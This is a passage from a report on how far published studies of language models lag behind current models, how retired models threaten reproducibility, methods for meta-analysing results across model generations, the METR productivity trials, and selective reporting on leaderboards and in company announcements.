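| | Papers on family A | Papers on family B | Average lag (quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Two years later, if habits had not changed | 70% | 30% | 6.6 |
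| Two years later, actual | 30% | 70% | 3.4 |

If habits had not changed, the average lag would have risen by 5.6 quarters. It rose by only 2.4, so the move from A to B offset 57% of the drift (1 − 2.4/5.6).

For the real data, Bin Tareaf and colleagues did the same calculation with slopes, the average rise in lag per quarter. With each family's share of papers fixed at its 2023 value, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the drift that researchers offset by moving to newer models is thus

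1 − 0.329/0.753 = 56%

with a confidence interval from 50% to 65%. To keep the lag constant, they would have had to offset all of it.

The lag is much less certain than these decimals suggest. The program counted "ChatGPT" without a version number as GPT-3.5, last released in early 2023, although ChatGPT has since run on several newer models. The published search pattern for GPT-4 also appears to miss the spelling "ChatGPT-4", so a paper that used only that name would count as a study of GPT-3.5 too. The 2,070 records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, so wrongly labelled papers could raise the average considerably. The team's list of release dates also ends in 2025. Its last DeepSeek model dates from early that year, although DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 in April 2026. Papers on the newest models therefore appear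 to test older models than they do.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed that each paper had used the newest version of a model family available at publication, which makes the lag look smaller. When they assumed the oldest version, the lag grew about twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter. They also found a rise of 0.237 quarters per quarter among papers on families that had received a new version since the start of 2024, although the missing 2026 releases probably account for some of that. The lag has very likely grown, but it could be several months longer or shorter than eighteen months.

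### Why randomised trials are further behind

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence on whether a tool helps patients or doctors, but they tend to test the oldest models. The newest model in the median trial was seven quarters old, compared with one quarter in the median preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that trials tested models a median of 4.62 quarters older than other empirical studies did (confidence interval 3.62 to 5.63). When they compared averages instead of medians, the difference was only 1.57 quarters and was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

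Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because of the models researchers choose, a choice they could change. They reject the explanation that trials take a long time. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% used a discontinued family, meaning one with no new release since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were 0.02 quarters behind the others (−0.50 to 0.55).

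However, the analysis can't really separate teams that chose an old model from teams that were slow to publish. A team that started a trial of GPT-3.5 in early 2023 chose a current model, but if it published in 2025, it counts among the teams that chose a discontinued one. For model families still in development, the analysis assumes that every team used the newest version, which hides delays. For example, a trial of the original GPT-4 that appeared in the third quarter of 2025 would get a lag of one quarter instead of the true ten, because OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in the previous quarter. This matters because only 22 trials tested models from these families, and half of them named GPT-4.

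The 62% may also be too high, because half of the 58 trials did not specify a version in the title or abstract. Some of those counted as GPT-3.5 may have given their participants a newer ChatGPT. Trials probably do describe older models than other studies, but it is unclear how much of this comes from researchers' choices.

### Distance from the best available model

Gringras and Salahshoor cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and they measure capability instead of age. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model read 112,303 titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that had tested a named language model on an applied task. For 12,668 of these, the team could calculate a gap:

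gap = ECI of the best model publicly available on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by 4.07 points per year of publication (3.75 to 4.45). The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models researchers tested improved at only about two thirds of that pace. The growth was uneven, with median gaps of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 and later.

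The gap depends heavily on the test date, which most papers don't give. Of 4,757 papers whose full text the team could analyse, only 877 (18%) stated when the researchers had run their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the release date of the model if that was later. An earlier date makes the gap smaller, because fewer good models existed then. The team had planned this rule before the analysis, along with a rule that an unversioned "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then tried alternatives to both:

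| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Tests 180 days before publication, "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.45 |
| Tests on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| "ChatGPT" means GPT-4o from May 2024 | 9.01 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model available in it | 2.21 |
| No papers with an unversioned "ChatGPT" | 7.49 |
| Only papers with a stated test date | 3.52 |

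The gap is positive in every row, so the finding that researchers usually test models below the frontier is fairly secure, but the size of the gap ranges from about 2 to 15 points. The figure for tests on the day of publication, 14.84 points, approximates how far the paper's best model is behind the frontier when readers first see the results. At 12.5 points a year, that is about 14 months of progress.

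The last row covers 746 papers, and its figure may be low for several reasons. Researchers may typically run their tests much earlier than 180 days before publication, in which case the main estimate is too high. Assuming a full year gives 3.83, which is close to 3.52. Researchers who report a test date may also be more careful and choose better models. In addition, the papers with readable full text come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 gaps were small. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would show how much of the difference comes from the dates alone.

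The "ChatGPT" rule affects 1,897 papers, and the full text of 189 of them names the actual model. For those 189, the rule gave too large a gap in 119 cases, the correct gap in 70, and too small a gap in none. The rule therefore overstates how far behind researchers are, but assuming they used the newest model would also be wrong. Of 75 papers with tests after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, 46 used an older model. Correcting only the 189 papers left the overall median at 10.45.

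Gringras and Salahshoor found no statistically significant difference in the gap between papers with negative conclusions about AI and papers with positive ones. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers, with a confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. People who doubt a negative finding often object that the researchers used an old model, but if old models were behind most negative findings, negative papers should have larger gaps. The interval excludes any sizeable difference in that direction, so the null result is fairly informative.

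The average includes both journals, where the gap was 0.90 points larger in negative papers, and preprints, where it was 1.72 points smaller. The papers also cover different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether a better model would change a particular negative result.

### Most of the delay comes before submission

If slow peer review caused the lag, journals could fix much of it. Gabashvili (2026) examined whether it does in *When Technology Outruns Science*, using 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other, with people or with a fixed standard. A preprint and its later journal version count as two publications.

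| Year | Median age of newest model (days) | Age exceeded by one publication in ten (days) | Appeared after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 365 | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 | 654 | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 | 996 | 92% |
| 2026 | 531 | 1,295 | 97% |

A successor here is a later model from the same developer or product line, whether or not it is better at the task.

For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili also had the date the journal received the manuscript. On that date, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old, and publication took another 137 days. Among articles with the necessary dates, 494 had a newest model with a successor by publication. For 398 of these (80.6%), the successor was out before the journal received the manuscript. Even with instant peer review, only about a fifth of the 494 would therefore have been published before the successor came out.

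This probably understates the role of peer review, because the submission date comes from the journal that finally published the article. Any months the article spent at journals that rejected it count as time before submission. The rest of that time could come from ethics approval, recruiting participants, writing, or starting with an old model, and the dates don't show which.

Preprints tend to cover newer models. The median age of the tested models was 218 days when researchers posted a preprint, compared with 299 days when a journal received a manuscript. The difference was 109 days after adjusting for the year and for how Gabashvili had found the paper. It was no longer significant in an analysis that also adjusted for which model the researchers had tested. But a model's identity largely determines its age, so that adjustment may have removed the difference being measured.

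Iacono found a larger difference in 40 papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026. The median age of the newest model tested was 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. He chose the 40 by hand to cover many topics, so these medians don't describe the whole field. Preprints can also test models as old as those in journal articles. In three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

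### Why one series levels off and the other rises

Gabashvili's median fell slightly from 2025 to 2026, while the average lag in the PubMed records kept rising. This is partly because longer lags among the oldest cases raise an average without changing the median. In Gabashvili's data, the threshold for the oldest tenth rose from 996 to 1,295 days over the same period.

The two audits also treat vague labels differently. Gabashvili left out papers that did not identify the version well enough to date it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept papers on "ChatGPT" and dated them to GPT-3.5, so each new paper with that label has a longer lag than the last, whichever model the researchers used.

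Finally, Gabashvili found papers in different ways in different years. Of the 687 papers from 2023 and 2024, 672 came from the reference lists of earlier reviews, but only 8 of the 732 from 2026 did, so changes between years may partly reflect where Gabashvili looked. This can't fully explain the levelling off, because the median also fell slightly, from 537 to 523 days, when only papers from direct searches are counted.

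Despite these differences, the audits roughly agree about the typical lag in medicine. The median age of the tested models was 14.2 months in the health-related publications in Gabashvili's sample. Gabashvili reports that Kim and colleagues found the same median in a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers.

### When the model is no longer available

Researchers can run a superseded model while its developer offers it. Once the developer retires a model it never released for download, nobody outside the company can run it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, 2026) looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that appeared most often in biomedical abstracts from 2022 to March 2026. They counted each use of a model in a paper separately and found 8,931 uses in 5,242 papers.

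In 42% of these uses, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. In 2.9%, the model was already retired at publication. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement. As of July 2026, OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that October. These two models made up about 42% of all uses. OpenAI also planned to retire the original GPT-5 in December 2026, 16 months after its release.

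The overall 42% depends on the two-year cutoff and on retirement schedules that developers can change. The figure will probably rise, because Wolfrath and colleagues assumed that models without an announced retirement date would never be retired. One of these was GPT-4o, with about 1,300 uses.

A failed replication is hard to interpret once the original model has been retired. If a second team repeats a study with a newer model and gets a different result, the original study may have been wrong or the models may differ. The team could find out by running both models on the same cases, but without the original model it can only check the first study's records. If the researchers published every answer the model gave, others can score those answers again, but they can't try a different prompt, add harder cases or see how much the answers vary between runs.

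Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem, but they made up only 12% of uses. Even without retiring a model, developers may update it silently or redirect requests to a different model under the same name, as Wolfrath and colleagues point out. A replication that appears to use the same model may therefore be testing a different one.

### When an old result still holds

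None of these audits shows that the older studies are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun the studies in any of the 18,574 papers with a newer model, and a gap of ten points or a lag of eighteen months does not show how much a particular result would change.

On some tasks, testing a newer model could change the result a great deal. Iacono cites developers' figures for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, on which GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The test setup also differed, so the newer model may not account for the entire gain. On tasks where the older model already got nearly everything right, a newer one has little room to improve, so the old score may still be about right.

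A finding that AI can't do something usually goes out of date faster than a finding that it can, because a newer model may well succeed where an older one failed. If an older model matched specialists on a set of cases, its successors can probably do so as well, although updates sometimes make a model worse at particular tasks.

Other findings depend less on the model. Iacono suggests that results about people and institutions, such as how far students trust an AI tutor or how a clinic reorganises its work, often stay valid longer than accuracy scores. An old study can also be what a buyer needs. A hospital that still uses the tested version learns more from a trial of it than from a benchmark score for its successor.

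Repeating at least part of a study with a newer model is the most direct way to find out whether its result still holds. Researchers rarely do this before they publish. In 35 of Iacono's 40 records, at least one tested model already had a successor when the record appeared, but only three records clearly included a rerun with a newer model.

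## Analysing results when the model changes between studies

Because researchers rarely rerun their tests, a reviewer usually has to compare results that different teams obtained with different models. The simplest approach is to record which model each team tested and include it in the analysis. In the six invented studies of AI and experts, plain pooling gave an average effect of 0.13, which did not match the results for either the oldest or the newest models.

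### Model generation as a moderator

A meta-regression is a regression of study results on features of the studies. With model generation as the only feature, the equation for study i is

g(i) = b₀ + b₁ × generation(i) + u(i) + e(i)

The generation is 0 for the oldest models, 1 for the middle ones and 2 for the newest, so b₀ is the effect for the oldest generation. b₁ is the change in the effect from one generation to the next. u(i) is any real difference between studies that the generation doesn't account for, and e(i) is chance error.

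For the six studies, b₁ is 0.45, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.60. The fitted effects are −0.32, 0.13 and 0.58. The results lie so close to this line that chance alone could explain the remaining scatter, and the estimate of τ² falls from 0.149 to zero. Reviewers usually report such a fall as a share:

share of heterogeneity explained = 1 − (τ² with the moderator / τ² without it)

Here the share is 100%.

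The regression adds little precision. Its interval for the newest generation runs from 0.39 to 0.77, while the two newest studies alone give 0.39 to 0.81. It mainly helps by giving the reviewer a separate estimate for each generation, so a buyer can look up the relevant one.

In return, the reviewer has to assume that each generation improved on the last by the same amount. The assumption is reasonable here, because the two steps were 0.40 and 0.50, but real releases are rarely so regular. The τ² estimate of zero is also uncertain, because with only six studies the data are compatible with a remaining τ of up to about 0.28.

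A more serious assumption is that nothing else changed along with the models. Suppose the oldest studies recruited senior specialists, the middle ones ordinary specialists and the newest ones trainees, with each group 0.30 weaker than the one before. Then only 0.15 of the slope would come from better AI, and the rest would come from weaker human participants. The regression output would be the same as if the whole slope came from better AI. Adding expertise as a second moderator wouldn't separate the two effects, because expertise changes in step with the model generation.

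### Three generations of exam results

*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 207 accuracy figures from 41 articles in which language models answered questions on anatomy, pharmacology and other biomedical subjects.

| OpenAI models | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
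| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2% to 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4% to 85.0% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0% to 91.9% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and OpenAI has since replaced them, so the table records past progress. It also has no human baseline.

Cheverko and colleagues found that model version explained 54.9% of the variance in the results. They also tested question type, question source and whether a model could probably find the question online, and none of these explained more than 3%. Almost half of the variance remains unexplained. For example, published gross anatomy scores for GPT-4 alone range from 62% to 100%.

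According to the review, the newest group was "more than six times as likely" as the oldest to answer correctly. That is a misreading of an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the newest group's odds were 6.36 times the oldest group's. The newest group's probability of answering correctly was 90.1%, only about one and a half times the oldest group's 59.3%, although it made only about a quarter as many errors.

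The choice of scale also affects how much progress seems to slow. In percentage points, the first step (22.6) was nearly three times the second (8.2). The regression used the logarithm of the odds, on which the steps were 1.14 and 0.71, a much milder slowdown. Log odds are usually the better scale for a regression on accuracy, because scores near 100% can't rise much.

Better models are the obvious explanation for the rise, but another is that newer models learn from more recent text, which may include the exam questions and their answers. Questions on the open web are the most likely to leak this way, so it is somewhat reassuring that being easy to find online explained so little. However, the reviewers often had to infer from context whether a question was online.

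Better prompting is a less plausible explanation, because Cheverko and colleagues kept only each model's first attempt and, as far as they could tell, only results from questions asked without worked examples or special instructions.

Differences between question sets are harder to rule out as an explanation. Half of the sets had 31 questions or fewer, and on a set of 31, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about 7 points too high or too low by chance. None of the moderators measured difficulty. If later teams happened to use easier questions, the newer models would look better than they are.

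Bicknell and colleagues' study is especially useful because it gave all three generations the same questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 got 60.0% right, GPT-4 81.1% and GPT-4o 90.4%. These figures are within a point of the pooled ones, so differences between question sets probably account for little of the overall rise, though leaked questions may have contributed to it.

### Testing old and new models on the same questions

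Giving an old and a new model the same questions removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, just as having AI and doctors read the same scans does. Keeping the language, scoring rules and judges the same removes their effects too.

*Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* (Elmaağaç, Özercan and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of three chatbots on the same 88 questions in May 2025 and May 2026. The questions came from European guidelines, whose relevant advice hardly changed between the two tests. Two urologists rated each answer's clinical usefulness from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had produced it or in which year.

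| Chatbot | Model in 2025 | Model in 2026 | Median rating in 2025 | Median rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | V4 | 3 | 5 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity AI | Sonar | 5 | 4 |

The urologists also flagged possible risks to patients in 7 of DeepSeek's 88 answers from 2025 and in none from 2026. Perplexity went from the best rating to the worst. An average over the three products would show steady progress and hide Perplexity's decline.

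Each chatbot answered each question only once a year, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. Because each chatbot combines a model with search tools and other software, the team also can't tell whether Perplexity's new model or its new way of finding sources caused the decline.

Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, found much less change. They tested newer versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on the 600 written questions of China's 2024 medical licensing exam, a year after testing older versions on the same questions. DeepSeek's score went from 92.0% (R1) to 91.0% (V3.2), and ChatGPT's from 87.2% (GPT-4o) to 89.3% (GPT-5.2). Neither change was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models "have entered a relatively mature stage" on fixed exams.

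That conclusion is too strong, at least for ChatGPT. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from about −1.5 to 5.8 points. GPT-4o had got 77 questions wrong, and a gain of 5.8 points would have removed almost half of those errors.

The team also gave up much of the advantage of using the same questions. Its chi-square test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from unrelated questions. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the questions on which the two models differ:

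z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions only the newer model got right, and c is the number only the older one got right. ChatGPT's total rose from 523 to 536, so b − c is 13, but the published totals don't determine b or c. If GPT-5.2 gained 20 questions and lost 7, z is 2.5 and the improvement is significant. If it gained 60 and lost 47, z is about 1.3 and the improvement could easily be chance.

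Leaked questions can't explain the lack of improvement in ChatGPT. GPT-5.2's training data run to August 2025, a year after the exam, so any leak would have helped the newer model. Wang and colleagues also tested the new versions on the 2025 exam but had no scores from the old versions to compare them with, partly because DeepSeek's website no longer offered R1. R1 is an open model, so someone with enough computing power could still run it.

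Each reuse of published questions makes leaks more likely. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, avoided most of this problem by using 1,173 reports from the internal systems of three Chinese hospitals. They tested 44 models, released between December 2024 and April 2026, on the same reports with the same prompts. Among the models that anyone can download, the most recent had higher overall scores, although models from the same period also differed a good deal. Six physicians completed a subset of 210 cases, so old and new models could be compared with the same human baseline. The physicians were better at spotting basic errors and judging how suspicious a finding was, while the models were better at drafting follow-up recommendations.

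Researchers can update an older comparison between a model and people in a similar way. If they kept the cases and the human answers, they can run a new model on those cases and have the same judges score everything again. This is far cheaper than recruiting new experts, but it assumes that experts today would answer as the original experts did.

### How the empathy review lost this evidence

Some reviewers discard such same-question comparisons. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies in which raters judged the empathy of written replies to patients. In nearly all of them, the raters didn't know whether a chatbot or a health professional had written each reply. On average, the chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

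Howcroft and colleagues divided the studies by model. Four studies of GPT-3.5 gave an effect of 0.51 (−0.14 to 1.16), and nine studies of GPT-4 gave 1.03 (0.71 to 1.35). The difference of 0.52 was not significant (p = 0.16), with a confidence interval of about −0.20 to 1.24. GPT-4 may have been no better than GPT-3.5, or better by more than a standard deviation.

This comparison is weak because the two groups of studies differ in much more than the model. The four GPT-3.5 studies covered neurology, a hospital reception, health questions on social media and dermatology, and their results ranged from −0.99 in dermatology to 1.91 on social media. With so few studies, one unusual setting can easily outweigh any effect of the model version.

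One team compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and oncologists on the same questions. Raters scored GPT-4 highest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then the oncologists. Howcroft and colleagues left this study out of their pooled analysis because including both models would have counted the same oncologists twice. They describe this as an "irresolvable conflict" between their two groups. They kept the GPT-4 results from another study, on plastic surgery, but dropped its GPT-3 results.

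Double counting is a genuine problem for the overall average, but not for a comparison of versions:

(GPT-4 − oncologists) − (GPT-3.5 − oncologists) = GPT-4 − GPT-3.5

The oncologists' scores cancel out when the two models are compared with each other, so this comparison doesn't count the oncologists twice. A reviewer can leave one of the models out of the main average and still pool the differences between versions in a separate analysis. A multilevel model that allows for the shared human group could also estimate both at once. One or two such studies would not settle whether GPT-4 was more empathetic, but they would be better evidence than comparing a dermatology study with a social media study.

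Even then, replies might seem more empathetic partly because they are longer. In two of the studies, chatbots lost some of their advantage when researchers limited reply length. If newer versions write more by default, a length limit could also narrow the gap between versions.

### Estimating an effect that keeps changing

When no team has tested old and new models side by side, the reviewer has to model the change statistically. The available methods can give quite different estimates for the newest generation, as the six invented studies show:

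| Method | Estimated effect for the newest generation |
|---|---|
| Cumulative meta-analysis, after all six studies | 0.13 |
| Down-weighting, weight halves with each generation | 0.33 |
| Down-weighting, weight halves twice with each generation | 0.46 |
| Random-walk model | 0.57 |
| Regression on generation | 0.58 |
| Average of the two newest studies | 0.60 |

A *cumulative meta-analysis* adds studies in order of date and recalculates the average each time. After k studies, it is

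M(k) = Σw(i)g(i) / Σw(i), summing over studies 1 to k

In the example, the average goes from −0.30 after the oldest two studies to −0.10 after four and 0.13 after six. Plotting these values is a good way to spot a trend. But every old study keeps its full weight, so the average always lags behind the current effect. If each new generation also improved by 0.45 and attracted two studies, the average would fall about 0.22 further behind with each generation.

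*Regression on release date or on a capability index* uses the same equation as before, with a date or a score in place of the generation number. The reviewer no longer has to decide what counts as a generation and can include models from several developers. The model's release date is better than the study's publication date because the time between the two varies greatly.

Release dates are a poor measure of ability when models of similar age differ in quality. Cheverko and colleagues treat Google's Gemini models, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's newer models as contemporaries, but in the review of exam questions Gemini averaged 75.5% and Copilot 69.4%, far below the 90.1% for OpenAI's newer models. An index such as the ECI handles these differences better, but it doesn't work for abilities that don't follow general capability, which may include empathy, or for older software that has no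 score. If researchers record only "ChatGPT", the reviewer has to guess the date or score, and random errors in these guesses make the estimated slope too flat.

*Down-weighting* keeps all the studies but gives older ones less influence:

w(i) = 0.5^(a(i)/h) / (SE(i)² + τ²)

Here a(i) is the age of the tested model and h is the half-life, the age at which a study counts half as much as a new one. The method needs no assumption about the direction of change, which helps if some updates make a product worse. Its weakness is that the half-life is mostly a matter of judgment, so a reviewer who chooses it after seeing the results can largely determine the conclusion. In the example, cutting the half-life from one generation to half a generation raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.46, though both figures are well below 0.60.

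Down-weighting can also discard good evidence, such as findings about people that still hold although the tested model is old.

In a *random-walk model*, the true effect θ takes a random step from each period to the next:

θ(t) = θ(t − 1) + step(t), where the steps have mean 0 and standard deviation q

g(i) = θ(t) + e(i), for a study of a model from period t

If q is zero, the effect never changes and the result is an ordinary fixed-effect average. If q is large, old studies provide little information about the present, and the current estimate depends almost entirely on the newest ones. The analyst estimates q from the data, so the data largely determine how quickly old results lose influence. In the example, a rough estimate of q is 0.43, which gives an effect of 0.57 for the newest generation, with a confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.77.

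That estimate of q comes from only two steps, so it could be badly wrong, and the interval doesn't account for this. The random walk works better with a long series of studies. It also assumes that one path describes every product, which would have been wrong for the three chatbots in the infertility study. Because it has no upward trend, its forecast for a fourth generation is again 0.57, while the regression line would reach 1.03. The six studies alone can't show which forecast is better.

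For most reviews of AI, regression on a capability index or release date is probably the best starting point, together with a separate average for the newest models. If the regression's estimate for the newest models differs much from that average, the trend is probably not a straight line. None of the methods can show whether an effect drifted because the models changed or for some other reason.

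### Trends that appear without better models

Results drift over time even in fields where the thing being studied isn't updated the way AI models are. In *Temporal Instability of Evidence Base* (2019), the ecologist Julia Koricheva and the statistician Elena Kulinskaya describe how average effects in ecology often shrink as studies accumulate, and sometimes vanish or change direction. They warn that a policy based on an early meta-analysis may rest on an effect that later studies don't support, and they urge reviewers to test routinely for trends over time.

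One cause is the order in which results appear. *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (Ioannidis and Trikalinos, 2005) found that in genetics the most extreme results on a question, in both directions, tended to come out early. A striking first finding attracts attention, and a striking refutation is then also easy to publish. The paper calls this the Proteus phenomenon, after the Greek god who kept changing shape. The pattern was clearer in genetics than in randomised trials.

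The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose the first published studies of a new use mostly report spectacular failures, because these are surprising and quick to write up. If later studies report more typical results, average performance will rise even if newer models are no better than older ones. A regression on release date would then make the newer models look better. Testing old and new models on the same questions would show no gain.

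### The human side changes too

The human side of a comparison between AI and people can also change between studies. Two trials by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how quickly this can happen.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was

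change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not mean later models would fail to speed up the same work.

METR's trial more likely differs from an earlier one at Google because of how the studies were designed than because of when they were run. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a test of older AI tools with 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024, and found that AI shortened the work by about 21%. Those engineers all did one task that the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on their own projects, which they knew extremely well. A regression of the two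 results on date would miss this difference and suggest that AI tools had become much worse within a year.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

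The returning developers' result went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, possibly because the models had improved. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much, because by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

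If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will underestimate the average time saved. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and that all the tasks would take equally long by hand. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back two fifths of the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure 25%. If the developer holds back all of them, it will measure 10%. Developers may hold back more tasks as AI gets better, so the measured effect could stay the same or even fall when the models improve.

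Other things changed between the trials as well. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. A reviewer who entered both trials in a meta-regression with the model's release date as the moderator would attribute the effects of all these changes to the models.

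Asking developers how much AI helps them avoids the need for an AI-free condition, but the first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers' estimates in the first trial had differed from the measured effect.

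A better solution is to let everybody use AI and vary only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Participants didn't have to work without AI, and they couldn't choose an easier task. However, the pilot covers only one task and can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

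## How selective reporting inflates results and how it is detected

In METR's second trial, some developers held back the tasks on which AI would have saved them the most time. Whole results can also go missing through publication bias, which occurs when the direction or significance of a result affects whether anyone publishes it. A reviewer who pools the published results then gets a skewed average, and adding more studies selected in the same way doesn't correct the skew.

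### Where results go missing

*Ten simple rules for interpreting and evaluating a meta-analysis* lists the usual ways results go missing: researchers don't submit a study or submit only part of it, journals reject negative results, and reviewers' searches miss some published studies. Studies of AI add another way, because running one more test often takes only a few minutes. A team can try ten prompts, five models and twenty benchmarks and report only the combination that worked.

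Suppose the team tries N prompts that are all equally good, and each score has a chance error with standard deviation σ. The highest score will on average be

expected best score = true score + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is 1.54 for ten prompts and 2.00 for 27. The best of ten equal prompts therefore scores about 1.5 standard deviations of noise too high. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a chance error of 1.8 points, so its best prompt will appear to score almost 83%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If all the prompts face the same questions, they share some of their luck, and with a correlation of 0.5 the excess falls from 2.8 points to 1.9.

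If some prompts really are better than others, choosing the best one makes sense, and part of the gain is real. The team can find out how much by testing that prompt again on new questions.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Some companies could test many unreleased variants at once and publish only the score they liked. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, and the researchers counted another 16 on the image leaderboard.

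The team submitted one model twice under different names to measure the role of luck. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. With the same standard error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high.

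Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so nobody outside the company and the website knows how much Meta gained. The paper's simulations don't establish the size of the effect either, because they give a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The paper discloses that some of the team work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Their main recommendation is that the site permanently publish every score, which would solve the problem whatever its size.

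Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the gap between them varies. If the developer reports only the five most favourable benchmarks, the average lead will be about 1.2 standard deviations of that variation. Unlike a lead that comes from a lucky prompt, this one may well survive a retest, because the model may really be better at those five tasks. The lead is misleading only if readers assume it extends to the other fifteen.

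### Missing denominators

Readers can learn little about a success rate from a list of successes unless they know how many attempts there were. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at the prices the company charges for its Sol model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If OpenAI tried only these ten problems, the success rate was 100%, but if it tried a thousand, the rate was 1%. In either case, the proofs show that the model can solve such problems.

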